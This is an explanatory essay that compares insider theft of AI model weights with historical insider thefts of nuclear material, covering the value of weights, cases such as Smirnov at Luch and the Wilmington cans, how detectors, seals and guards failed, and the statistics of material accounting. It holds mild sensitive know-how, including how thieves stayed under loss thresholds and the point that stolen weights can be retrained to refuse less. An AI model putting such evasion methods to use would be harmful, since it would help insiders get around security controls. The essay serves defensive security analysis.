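# Insider Theft of AI Model Weights and the Lessons of Nuclear Material Accounting

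## AI model weights, nuclear material and insiders

Insider theft of AI model weights is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model by someone its developer trusts with access. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Operators of nuclear plants have faced a similar threat since the 1960s, that an employee authorised to be in the building will steal plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). They and their regulators responded with measurement, bookkeeping, seals, statistical tests and rules against working alone. Some of these methods may help an AI company detect theft by its own staff.

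### What a thief gets with the weights

A large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, is a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations (its architecture) with a very large number of adjustable values. Training repeatedly adjusts those values, using an enormous body of text and other data, until the model's output is good. The final values are the weights, which are stored on disks as ordinary files. In a study of how to protect weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of leading models in the terabytes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, referred to "multi-terabyte model weights" in its February 2026 risk report. Moving that much data across a network unnoticed would be hard, but it would fit on a few portable drives.

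The files are small relative to the cost of producing them. RAND cited figures of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. By July 2026, the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI's database, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. Two much smaller Chinese companies showed the same pattern, with final runs taking about 23 percent of the spending at MiniMax and 12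 percent at Z.ai. Someone who steals the weights therefore gets the result of all this work without paying for it. The weights hold most of the value of a finished model but rather less of the value of a research programme, because much of the know-how for building the next model is in code, notes and people's heads.

RAND judged that a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use stolen weights. The computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time of the study. The architecture is so much smaller than the weights that an engineer can steal it by memorizing it, and a thief might also be able to work it out from the structure of the stolen files.

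A thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission. Customers normally use a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their text to the company's computers and returns the model's reply. The company can filter this traffic, keep records of it and cut off anyone who abuses the service. It can do none of this with a copy running on the thief's own machines. The copy will still refuse some requests because it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can reduce those refusals with further training. Anthropic itself offers a version of Claude for national security work that has been given extra training to refuse less.

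An incident in the spring of 2026 shows why this difference matters. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access path stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. Nobody took weights. If the contractors had held a copy of the model, Anthropic could not have stopped them from using it by closing the path.

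### Why the material is the hard part of a bomb

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. The fissile materials used in weapons are, in practice, plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Mined uranium is unsuitable because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which is fissile, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, classes uranium as highly enriched when that share is 20 percent or more. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor and must then be chemically separated from the rest of the spent fuel. The chemistry is well established and easier than enrichment, but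 the fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavily shielded plants with remote-handling equipment, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains.

A terrorist group could not build plants of this sort, but it may be able to build a crude bomb if it can get HEU that a state has already made. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) therefore found that acquiring enough HEU is the most difficult step in building an improvised nuclear device. For governments too, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* (2008) calls producing the material the hardest step in making nuclear weapons. The amount that could be stolen is large. As of May 2022, more than 20 countries together held about 1,250 tons of HEU and 550 tons of separated plutonium.

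Producing model weights, like producing nuclear material, takes an industrial effort that few can afford. Using either takes much less, and theft lets someone skip the expensive part.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for HEU, 25 kg of the uranium-235 it contains. A thief would need 125 kg of uranium enriched to only 20 percent to obtain that much uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacture and are not critical masses, the minimum amounts needed for a chain reaction. The National Academies treat 8 kg as the amount that a device requires, which is a stronger claim than the IAEA's definition supports.

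Critics think the threshold is far too high. A paper from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued for cutting both values by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* revisits the proposal. The dispute matters in practice because the significant quantity determines how small a loss inspectors try to notice.

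How quickly inspectors try to detect missing nuclear material depends on how long it would take to turn that material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or HEU metal, one to three weeks for pure oxides or other compounds, and one to three months for material still in spent fuel, assuming the thief has everything else ready. Model weights need no such conversion. A thief with the right computers could run the model as soon as the files arrive, so there is very little time in which late detection would still be useful.

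### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to a site, system or material who misuses that access, alone or for others. The IAEA's 2020 guide *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* distinguishes insiders from burglars by their access, authority and knowledge. Access is the right to enter places, handle material or log in to systems, including remotely. Authority is the power to carry out operations and give orders. Knowledge is familiarity with the plant, which can include how to get round its alarms and material accounting.

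One of these can be enough. The guide's example is a manager at headquarters who rarely visits the plant but can issue a counterfeit delivery order. At an AI company, the counterpart might be a director who cannot open the weights but can approve someone else's request to open them.

Anthropic distinguishes between insiders by access alone. Its term "sophisticated insider" means someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request such access for a limited time, so an ordinary engineer may qualify.

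People become insiders by different routes, and the route affects who might notice them. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, compared ten espionage cases from 1941 to 2001 with seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological sites. Most of the spies had volunteered, several after an upheaval such as a divorce. Money was a motive in seven of the ten espionage cases and five of the seven nuclear ones. Seventeen cases not drawn at random cannot give reliable rates, but they are evidence against the idea that a foreign intelligence service always has to approach the insider first.

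Others act because someone has recruited them or forced them through blackmail or threats. An outsider can also use an employee without their knowledge, for instance when the employee clicks on a malicious link and gives away a working login. A background check can't reveal a motive in such employees because they have none.

A contractor may belong to any of these groups, since the term describes a person's employment rather than their motive. The IAEA counts contractors as potential insiders, along with vendors, emergency crews and visiting inspectors. Two of the seven nuclear cases involved temporary contract workers. One was Rodney Wilkinson, who stole the blueprints of South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station while working there and took them to the African National Congress (ANC), which was fighting the apartheid government. The ANC encouraged and trained him to sabotage the plant,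 and he returned on a second temporary contract to do it. He began as a volunteer and ended as something close to a recruit, so the labels are more useful for thinking about defences than for classifying people.

In seven of the ten espionage cases, the spy collected secrets in the course of normal duties. Camp and Williams found that seeking more access was risky because it drew the attention of colleagues and investigators. Colleagues also know and trust insiders, who may spend months or years on a plan, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*.

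The theft can be abrupt, with everything taken at once, or protracted, in amounts too small for the plant's instruments to detect. In a 2010 cable that WikiLeaks released, Anne Patterson, the US ambassador to Pakistan, worried less about militants stealing a whole weapon than about a worker at a government facility who "could gradually smuggle enough material out to eventually make a weapon". The Intercept's *Obama's Nuclear Security Summit Overlooks 98 Percent of the World's Bomb-Ready Uranium* (2016) quotes the cable.

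According to the IAEA guide, an insider who relies on stealth and avoids violence might risk detection but probably not identification, and would likely give up if the chance of being identified were high. If so, a record that ties each act to a name may deter such insiders more than an alarm that shows only that something has happened.

### Sealed rods and powder in pipes

Nuclear accountants treat a sealed fuel rod differently from a batch of uranium powder. The rod is an item with its own identity, which an inspector can find on a list, count and check that nobody has opened. Most reactors and fuel stores keep all their material as items, so their records should match their stock exactly. A discrepancy of one rod means either a clerical mistake or a missing rod, and somebody has to find out which. Counting alone is not enough, because a thief can replace an item with a dummy, so inspectors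 also measure items without opening them.

Bulk material includes powder, liquid, gas, and fuel pellets when there are too many to number individually. Staff at enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants can't count material such as powder, so they weigh it, sample it and analyse the samples, and each step has some error. Some material also stays behind in pipes, filters and the corners of equipment, where it is hard to measure. Accountants call this material hold-up and mostly estimate it from models of the equipment, which is less certain than their ordinary measurements. Workers find some of it only when they dismantle the plant.

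A material balance compares the amount of nuclear material a plant should hold, according to its records, with the amount measured there. At a plant that handles material in bulk, the two usually differ even if nobody has stolen anything. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and judging whether it is due to error or theft requires statistics. A single factory can handle the same uranium both in bulk and as countable items. The uranium arrives as powder, from which a few grams may go missing unnoticed, and leaves in sealed rods that can be counted, so the loss of even one is obvious.

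A file of model weights can be accounted for as a single item, like a nuclear fuel rod. It has a name and an exact content, and a computer can check whether a single digit has changed. Weights should be easier to account for than plutonium processed in bulk, some of which sticks to the pipes. But a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. This raises the question of which nuclear methods for detecting insiders would also work for a file.

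The evidence on this is uneven. Case reports show how real insiders got material or files out, but they cover only thefts that somebody noticed, and Camp and Williams had just seven public nuclear cases. Statistical theory can give the smallest loss that a plant's measurements should reveal if the theory's assumptions hold, and plant records show how often they did. Audits can establish whether people follow a rule, at least during the audit. The evidence AI companies publish is largely their own description of their controls, and Anthropic withheld parts of its risk report on public safety grounds. Such documents are better evidence of what controls a company has set up than of whether those controls would stop a thief. In technical tests, researchers measure this directly by trying to beat a control, though usually on a system much simpler than the one a real insider would know from daily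 work.

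## Thefts of nuclear material by insiders

### Uranium in small vials

In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, stole about 1.5 kg of HEU from the Luch Scientific Production Association, an institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, that developed nuclear reactors for spacecraft. Frontline's *Podolsk, Russia* calls him the first known thief of weapons-grade material. He had worked at Luch for more than 25 years. According to CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, his duties included weighing HEU, accounting for it and dispensing it to research teams. He could therefore both take uranium and record how much there was.

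Smirnov described his method in a 1996 interview, which Frontline titled *Yuri Smirnov* (his first name is Leonid). Inflation had outrun his salary, and he had read a newspaper article about people who stole 1,200 grams of uranium. He said Luch kept track of every gram but accepted about 3 percent as "irretrievable" because of spills and other losses. A neat worker lost less. When his colleagues went out to smoke, he measured some uranium into a sample vial, wiped the outside with a chemical solution, checked it with a Geiger counter and put it in his pocket. The plant had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched bags. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony. The next day he took the vial back to the plant and threw it in with the waste for burning.

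Luch's loss allowance hid the theft. If 1,000 grams of uranium went into a process and the plant expected 970 back, a careful worker who recovered 980 could keep 10 and hand over 970, and the books would balance. Smirnov put his own share at about 1 percent a month. In *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security*, Mytsykov (1995), then an aide to Russia's prosecutor general, likewise described the stolen uranium as process surplus that nobody had accounted for. Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the Urals, also had a loss allowance, with normal losses ranging from 0.08 to 0.85 percent. That is 0.8 to 8.5 kg per tonne of material, and the top of the range is more than the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium.

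A vial held roughly 60 grams, so Smirnov must have filled about 25 of them to reach the 1,538 grams investigators later counted. He remembered this taking three and a half months, but a 2002 report on nuclear smuggling by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gave five. Most databases put the uranium's enrichment at 90 percent, but *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova 2002), a review of cases from the former Soviet Union, notes that an IAEA analyst gave 45 percent. Even at 90 percent, Smirnov had only about an eighteenth of a significant quantity.

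Police caught Smirnov on 9 October 1992 at Podolsk station, where he was about to take a train to Moscow to look for a buyer. He said he had stopped to greet some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries from their factory, and that the officers arrested the whole group. According to GAO, the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. The police were not looking for uranium in either account. A court gave him three years' probation. Luch's books had never shown any uranium missing. Smirnov said that Luch therefore could not add the recovered uranium back to its totals and did not know what to do with it.

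### Two cans from Wilmington

On the night of Friday 26 January 1979, someone drove about 66 kg of uranium out of the General Electric (GE) fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, in the back of a car. NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. thwarts uranium plot* reported that the FBI arrested David Dale, aged 39, six days later on a charge of trying to extort $100,000 from the company. Dale was a temporary employee of a subcontractor. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979) gives the fullest description of the theft, but it is based on preliminary information.

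According to the circular, the man worked the day shift that Friday and drove back at 10:50 p.m. with the incoming night shift. His contractor's badge was yellow, and he thought he needed one with a blue background to enter the area he wanted. He showed the guard his Florida driver's licence, which was blue, and had allegedly got in with it before. Inside the site, a gate should have kept his car away from the building, but somebody had removed it to install truck scales. He opened the laboratory where he normally worked with his own key and collected protective clothing, a cart and a shipping container. The door to the radiation-controlled area was usually locked, but that night a faulty lock had left it ajar. He took two 5-gallon cans of uranium dioxide powder, wheeled them to his car and drove out just before midnight. After midnight, he would have had to sign out.

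On Monday morning the plant's general manager found a sample of the powder at his office door with a letter demanding $100,000 by Thursday. The writer threatened to send samples to newspaper editors, senators and anti-nuclear groups, and later to scatter a can of powder through a large city. The uranium was enriched to only 2.6 percent, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission document list, so it could not be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The letter quoted the serial numbers of two cans, and the manager confirmed that both were missing from their assigned places. Analysts at the Los Alamos laboratory judged the threat real mainly because nobody could find the cans, according to their message to the FBI, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) later released.

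GE may have known about the loss before the letter turned up. Hendry wrote in *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident* (1980) that the company's system had detected the missing cans and that an internal investigation was already under way. The Texas Observer (1981) also credited a fairly simple computer tracking system with uncovering the theft hours before the letter. However, Hendry worked for GE, and the regulator's circular confirms only that the accounting system identified the missing cans as designed. The circular does not give the time of detection.

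GE could identify the two missing cans within a weekend, while Luch did not notice any loss in five months. The powder at Wilmington was in numbered cans, each with an assigned place, so GE could account for it by item and check that each can was there. This kind of check works only if the theft leaves an empty place, so it would not detect someone copying a file.

GE's physical security did much worse than its accounting. The theft depended on a missing gate, a faulty lock and a guard who did not look closely at a badge. Even so, the regulator's inspection found that GE had broken no rules.

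### Submarine fuel near Murmansk

Fuel rods are items too, and in 1993 thieves twice stole them from naval sites near Murmansk, in Russia's far north-west. The first theft was on 29 July at Andreeva Guba, a naval base designed to keep outsiders away from its nuclear stores. According to Frontline's *Andreeva Guba*, which draws on the military prosecutor's account, the thieves cut an exposed alarm wire that ran along the ground, prised the padlock off a storehouse and took two rods, each eight feet long. They cut out the section containing the uranium, 1.8 kg enriched to 36 percent, and hid it in the woods outside the base.

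The guard at the alarm post that night, a sailor called Antonov, was one of the thieves. Without his help, the cut wire might have brought other guards, but because he was on duty, he became a suspect as soon as security officers found the rods missing. He and another sailor, Popov, confessed. *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995* (Ewell, 1998) gives their sentences as four and five years. Both said that two officers had helped them, but the court acquitted the officers for lack of proof.

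In November 1993 a naval officer carried about 4.5 kg of uranium, enriched to 20 percent, out of the Sevmorput shipyard. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'* reports that his brother, who worked there, had told him it was poorly guarded. The group kept the uranium in a garage for several months while they looked for a buyer. In June 1994 a suspect's brother asked a co-worker to help find a buyer, and the co-worker went to the authorities. Two men received sentences of three and a half years, and a third went free.

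Staff will notice a missing item only if they check. In 1992 thieves took a 280 kg fuel assembly from the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania. According to Ewell, the plant discovered the theft during a routine inventory the following year, and one of the thieves, a former guard, gave himself up in 1997. At Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian weapons laboratory, a storekeeper stole 5.5 kg of uranium-238 along with platinum, titanium and tantalum. Mytsykov reports that investigators could not establish whether anything was missing from the store, because no one had taken an inventory.

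### How far the insider pattern extends

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, reports that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, somebody removed bulk material without anyone at the site noticing, and Bunn and Sagan infer that insiders were responsible for those thefts as well.

This inference is sensible because an outsider would have to get in, find the material and leave without a trace, whereas Smirnov only had to wait for a smoking break. The inference is weaker for a site that has stopped functioning. Potter and Sokova describe an institute in Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, that inspectors could not reach for years because of civil conflict. When Russian inspectors arrived in 1997, they found the institute abandoned and about 2 kg of HEU listed in a 1992 inventory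 missing. Either a former employee or an outsider might have taken it.

Guards deserve particular attention because they took part in the thefts at Andreeva Guba and Ignalina. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of thefts from guarded sites outside the nuclear industry, in which guards carried out 41 percent of the insider thefts. They also warn against planning only for insiders who act alone. Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database, yet none of the nuclear security experts in one survey rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

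Their main nuclear example of a conspiracy is a 1998 plot by workers in Russia's Chelyabinsk region to steal 18.5 kg of HEU, potentially enough for a bomb. The evidence for this plot is poor, because Potter and Sokova found no reports of a trial and some Russian researchers suspect that the local security service invented it to impress its headquarters. The two Murmansk thefts are better evidence that insiders work together, since each led to the conviction of more than one person.

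### Why colleagues and alarms miss insiders

Bunn and Sagan's first "worst practice" is to assume that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. They think organisations that regard their staff as a carefully screened elite make this mistake easily. Luch fits the description. Smirnov called it an elite plant where whole families worked. When the interviewer asked why he had no close calls, he replied, "Because who would suspect me?" Screening him when he was hired would not have helped, because by his account he had no thought of stealing until prices rose in 1992.

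Workers do not always report warning signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access to parts of them. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did. His remarks became an issue only after his arrest in Yemen in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. Bunn and Sagan do not connect him with any theft or sabotage at the plants, so his case is evidence only about reporting.

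They also cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. In 97 percent of the cases, supervisors or co-workers had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand. Managers can't tell from that figure what share of employees who show worrying behaviour become saboteurs, which is probably tiny. Smirnov, by his own account, gave his colleagues no cause for suspicion.

Equipment can make up for some of this, if it works and people use it properly. A radiation detector at the exit might have caught Smirnov. But a security expert at the Livermore weapons laboratory told Bunn that he had tested one such detector with a radioactive sample its manufacturer supplied. The manufacturer was confident the device would detect the sample, but he carried it through undetected three times out of five. Human searches can fail about as often. Mytsykov reports that when officials sent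 people out of a Russian plant with material as a test, the sentries let through one in every two or three.

Seals have a similar weakness. A study of 120 types found that all of them could be defeated without inspectors noticing, in about five minutes on average, using materials from a hardware shop.

An insider also learns when a control is off. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, people leaving the vault passed through a sensitive American detector and then a less sensitive Russian one. On Thursdays, a neighbouring building made medical isotopes and released enough radiation to set off the American detector, so staff switched it off that day. Everyone who worked there knew this. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, even checked whether he was under investigation by searching the bureau's database for his name. A company that relies on access logs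 to catch staff who copy weights would have the same problem if those staff could read the logs.

False alarms also make guards less attentive. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American weapons site in Tennessee, and hammered on the wall of a building that stored HEU before anyone checked the alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months. The protesters were outsiders who may have known none of this, but an employee could have used these weaknesses to plan a theft.

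### What the recorded cases leave out

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database is the main international record of nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, of which 359, or nearly 8 percent, were likely linked to trafficking or malicious use. Under the definitions in the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, 1,120 of the rest had too little information to judge, and 3,147 probably had no such link.

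Nuclear Engineering International reported that 730 of the incidents were thefts or attempted thefts, and that almost 55 percent of these happened during transport. Very few involved anything like Smirnov's uranium. Most of the stolen items are radioactive sources from industry or medicine, which thieves may take for resale or scrap value, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Of the 290 incidents of trafficking or malicious use in the database by the end of 2019, 12 involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*.

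These numbers depend on what governments choose to report. The count rose from 147 incidents in 2024, which the IAEA (2025) called in line with the historical average, to 236 in 2025. But the IAEA attributed the increase to retrospective reporting, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything that year. When Potter and Sokova compiled their list of cases in 2002, the IAEA's database was missing the thefts at Podolsk, Andreeva Guba and Sevmorput. Its entries for 1993 to 2001 totalled 8.73 kg of stolen and recovered HEU and plutonium, compared with more than 40 kg in a Stanford University database. Potter and Sokova's total is close to Stanford's, but it includes 18.5 kg from the doubtful Chelyabinsk plot.

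Most thieves come to light only when they try to sell the material, and better reporting would not remove this bias. GAO listed 20 smuggling cases involving weapons-usable material since 1992 and attributed 17 to police investigations, several of which used officers posing as buyers. It attributed none to a plant's material accounts, although it also wrote that security officers at Andreeva Guba found the fuel missing before they caught the thieves. Smirnov had no buyer when he started stealing, and the Sevmorput group were discovered because they asked around for one. A thief who already had a buyer would not need to look for one, so amateurs are probably overrepresented in the known cases.

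Ewell describes a scheme by a more capable insider, the director of a factory within the Mayak complex. He had his staff falsify customs papers for exports of iridium-192, a radioactive isotope that is of no use in a bomb. The exports went on for at least two years and were discovered only because the factory sent one shipment through St Petersburg instead of the local customs post. More experienced inspectors there noticed that the shipment's radiation did not match the paperwork.

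Some seized material comes from thefts that nobody has traced. In 12 of the 18 cases on Potter and Sokova's list, the site the material came from was unknown or unconfirmed. In 2011 police in Moldova intercepted HEU that a former policeman had brought to the capital in a shopping bag. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), this was the third such case in more than a decade, and all the material appeared to come from the same restricted military site in Russia. Either staff at the site never noticed the losses or officials kept them quiet.

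The seizures prove that some thefts go undetected but not how many. Nobody knows the total number of thefts, so the detection rate cannot be calculated. Eighteen known cases would be 90 percent of the total if there had been 20 thefts, but only 9 percent if there had been 200. Adding up the unexplained shortages at nuclear plants, such as the one at Apollo in Pennsylvania, would not give the total, because a shortage need not mean a theft. A single case is enough to show that a method works, however, and Smirnov's shows that someone who handles both the material and the records can steal without exceeding the accepted loss.

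## The statistics of missing material

Luch accepted a fixed loss of about 3 percent, and Smirnov kept his thefts below that limit. A plant can set a better limit by calculating how large a discrepancy its measurement errors alone would cause, and investigating anything larger. The same calculation gives the smallest theft that the accounts are likely to reveal, which can be more than 200 kg at a large plutonium plant.

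### A balance that never reaches zero

A material balance covers one part of a plant over one period, normally between two occasions when staff measure the stock. The formula for material unaccounted for is:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the month with 120.0 kg of plutonium, receives 50.0 kg and ships 46.0 kg. It should then hold 124.0 kg. If staff measure 123.4 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.6 kg. If they measure 124.5 kg, MUF is −0.5 kg, an apparent gain. A negative figure must come from a measurement error or from material that staff missed in an earlier balance.

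Measurement error keeps even an honest plant from getting exactly zero, as Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of a guide to the laboratory's accounting software, explains. Hold-up in the equipment adds to the discrepancy and can grow from one balance to the next, according to Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*

Some plutonium also leaves with the waste, for instance in sludge or the chopped-up metal tubes that held the reactor fuel. Lyman (2005) explains in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that instruments which work well on pure material perform poorly on such mixtures. If staff record 1 kg of plutonium in a batch of waste that contains 1.5 kg, the other 0.5 kg becomes part of MUF.

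Theft has the same effect on the balance as hold-up or badly measured waste, so when inspectors report a possible theft, it may well be a false alarm. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that if inspectors wait until they have found the cause, the warning may come too late.

### How large an honest discrepancy should be

Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error alone would produce. If the errors follow a bell curve and no material is missing, about two-thirds of balances fall within one sigma of zero and about 95 percent within two.

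Accountants calculate sigma-MUF by squaring the standard error of each term in the balance, adding the squares and taking the square root. In the example above, suppose the standard error is 0.6 kg for each inventory and 0.3 kg each for receipts and shipments. The squares add up to 0.90, so sigma-MUF is about 0.95 kg. A MUF of 0.6 kg is unremarkable, but a MUF of 3 kg would be more than three sigmas from zero, and somebody should look for the cause.

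This only works if the plant's measurement errors are estimated accurately. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, warned in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that overestimating sigma hides real losses, while underestimating it causes too many false alarms. The office doubted some of the evidence behind published error estimates because most of it came from clean, well-understood samples, often measured by the best available analysts. Routine measurements in a busy plant may be less accurate. The IAEA had begun to check this by comparing its own measurements with the plants' measurements of the same material, and had collected more than 50,000 such pairs.

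### The smallest loss an alarm will catch

If nobody steals anything, MUF varies around zero. A theft of an amount L shifts the average to L but leaves the spread the same. The accountant has to choose the alarm level that best separates these two cases.

Suppose the plant will tolerate a false alarm in 5 percent of honest balances. A value drawn from a bell curve is more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average 5 percent of the time, so the alarm level must be 1.645 sigma. Suppose the plant also wants to catch a theft 95 percent of the time. Then L must be so large that MUF falls below the alarm level only 5 percent of the time, which means that L must be another 1.645 sigma above it. The smallest loss that meets both conditions is:

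L = 1.645 sigma + 1.645 sigma = 3.29 sigma

The alarm level and the detectable loss are easy to confuse. A measured shortfall of 1.645 sigma sets off the alarm, but a thief who took exactly that amount would have an even chance of going undetected, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the measured shortfall as to enlarge it. The Office of Technology Assessment put the chance of detecting a one-sigma theft at about 26 percent.

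In the American Physical Society's *Physics and Society* (1990), James Lovett, a former IAEA official, considered a large reprocessing plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. With a measurement error of 1 percent, sigma-MUF for an annual balance is 80 kg. The alarm level is 132 kg, and the smallest loss with a 95 percent chance of detection is 263 kg, or about 33 significant quantities.

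Even if everyone at the plant measured properly, an insider who took one significant quantity, 8 kg, would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. The accounts would therefore be almost useless for detecting that theft.

Published thresholds for plants of this size vary because analysts assume different amounts of plutonium in the fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed that 800 tonnes of spent fuel contained 6,400 kg, which gives a sigma of 64 kg and a detectable loss of 211 kg. If better instruments cut the error from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the detectable loss would fall in proportion to about 42 kg, which is still five significant quantities.

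### Monthly balances and errors that repeat

An annual balance may also come too late. The IAEA aims to detect an abrupt loss of unirradiated plutonium within a month, but somebody who stole plutonium in January could have it for most of a year before the plant calculated its balance.

If the plant draws up a balance every month, each one covers only about 667 kg of throughput. An error of 1 percent is then 6.7 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is 22 kg. This calculation ignores errors in measuring the opening and closing stocks, but it shows why shorter periods help. A theft of 25 kg in March would probably show up in that month's balance but not in the annual one.

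Someone who took 2 kg every month would probably pass each monthly test. An accountant who adds up twelve months of results may detect the theft, depending on whether the measurement errors are random or systematic.

Random errors vary between measurements, making the stock look too large in some months and too small in others, so over a year they partly cancel. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of months. Over twelve months it is 6.7 kg times 3.46, or 23 kg, which makes the smallest detectable loss 76 kg.

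A systematic error is the same every time, perhaps because somebody calibrated an instrument against a slightly wrong standard. Repeating the measurements does not reduce it. If the instrument reads 1 percent too high for material entering the plant, it creates an apparent loss of 6.7 kg every month, or 80 kg after a year. If it reads 1 percent too low, an insider could take 6.7 kg every month and MUF would still average zero. The accountant does not know which way the instrument errs, so the uncertainty for the year is twelve times the monthly figure and the detectable loss rises back to 263 kg.

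Real plants have both kinds of error. If each contributes half of the monthly variance (the square of sigma), the detectable loss over a year is about 194 kg, much closer to the systematic result than to the random one.

| How the material goes missing | Sigma (kg) | Smallest loss detected 95% of the time (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any time, with one annual balance | 80 | 263 | 33 |
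| All in one month, with monthly balances | 6.7 | 22 | 2.7 |
| Over a year, random errors only | 23 | 76 | 9.5 |
| Over a year, half random and half systematic | 59 | 194 | 24 |
| Over a year, systematic errors only | 80 | 263 | 33 |

Systematic errors do cancel in one part of the balance, the change in inventory. If a tank holds 100 kg at the start and end of the month, and the same instrument reads 1 percent high both times, staff will record 101 kg twice and the difference will be correct. Errors in measuring material that passes through the plant do not cancel this way, because staff measure inputs and outputs at different points, usually with different techniques. Recalibration helps if each new calibration has its own independent error, since the errors then vary from month to month and partly cancel. In 1995, however, the Office of Technology Assessment cited IAEA experts who reported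 that biases in measuring plutonium solutions were still above 1 percent, ten times the target.

Drawing up more balances does not produce the improvement from 263 kg to 76 kg. January's closing inventory is also February's opening inventory, so it is subtracted in January's balance and added in February's. When the accountant adds up the year's monthly balances, the inventories in between cancel, leaving exactly the annual balance. If the errors were random, an annual balance would also have a sigma of 23 kg.

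In the 1980s the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech proved a more general result, which Sandia National Laboratories summarises. If a loss is spread over a fixed period in an unknown pattern, the test with the best chance of detecting it uses only the total for the period. Splitting the period into months, or the plant into smaller areas, does not improve that chance and can reduce it. Splitting does help detect an abrupt loss and show where and when material went missing. Knowing this helps a plant resolve alarms and recover the material, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting* (1995).

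### The price of testing often

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent means one false alarm every 20 years on average if the plant tests once a year. If it tests every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent (1 − 0.95¹²). With weekly tests, it is 93 percent. These figures treat the tests as independent, which is only roughly true because neighbouring balances share an inventory.

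The plant can bring the annual false-alarm rate back down to 5 percent by raising the alarm level of each monthly test from 1.645 to about 2.63 sigma, so that each test gives a false alarm only 0.43 percent of the time. This raises the smallest loss that the plant can reliably detect in one month from 22 kg to about 28 kg. For this reason, *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems* (Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues, 1982) required methods for analysing a series of balances to control the overall false-alarm rate, not only the rate for each test.

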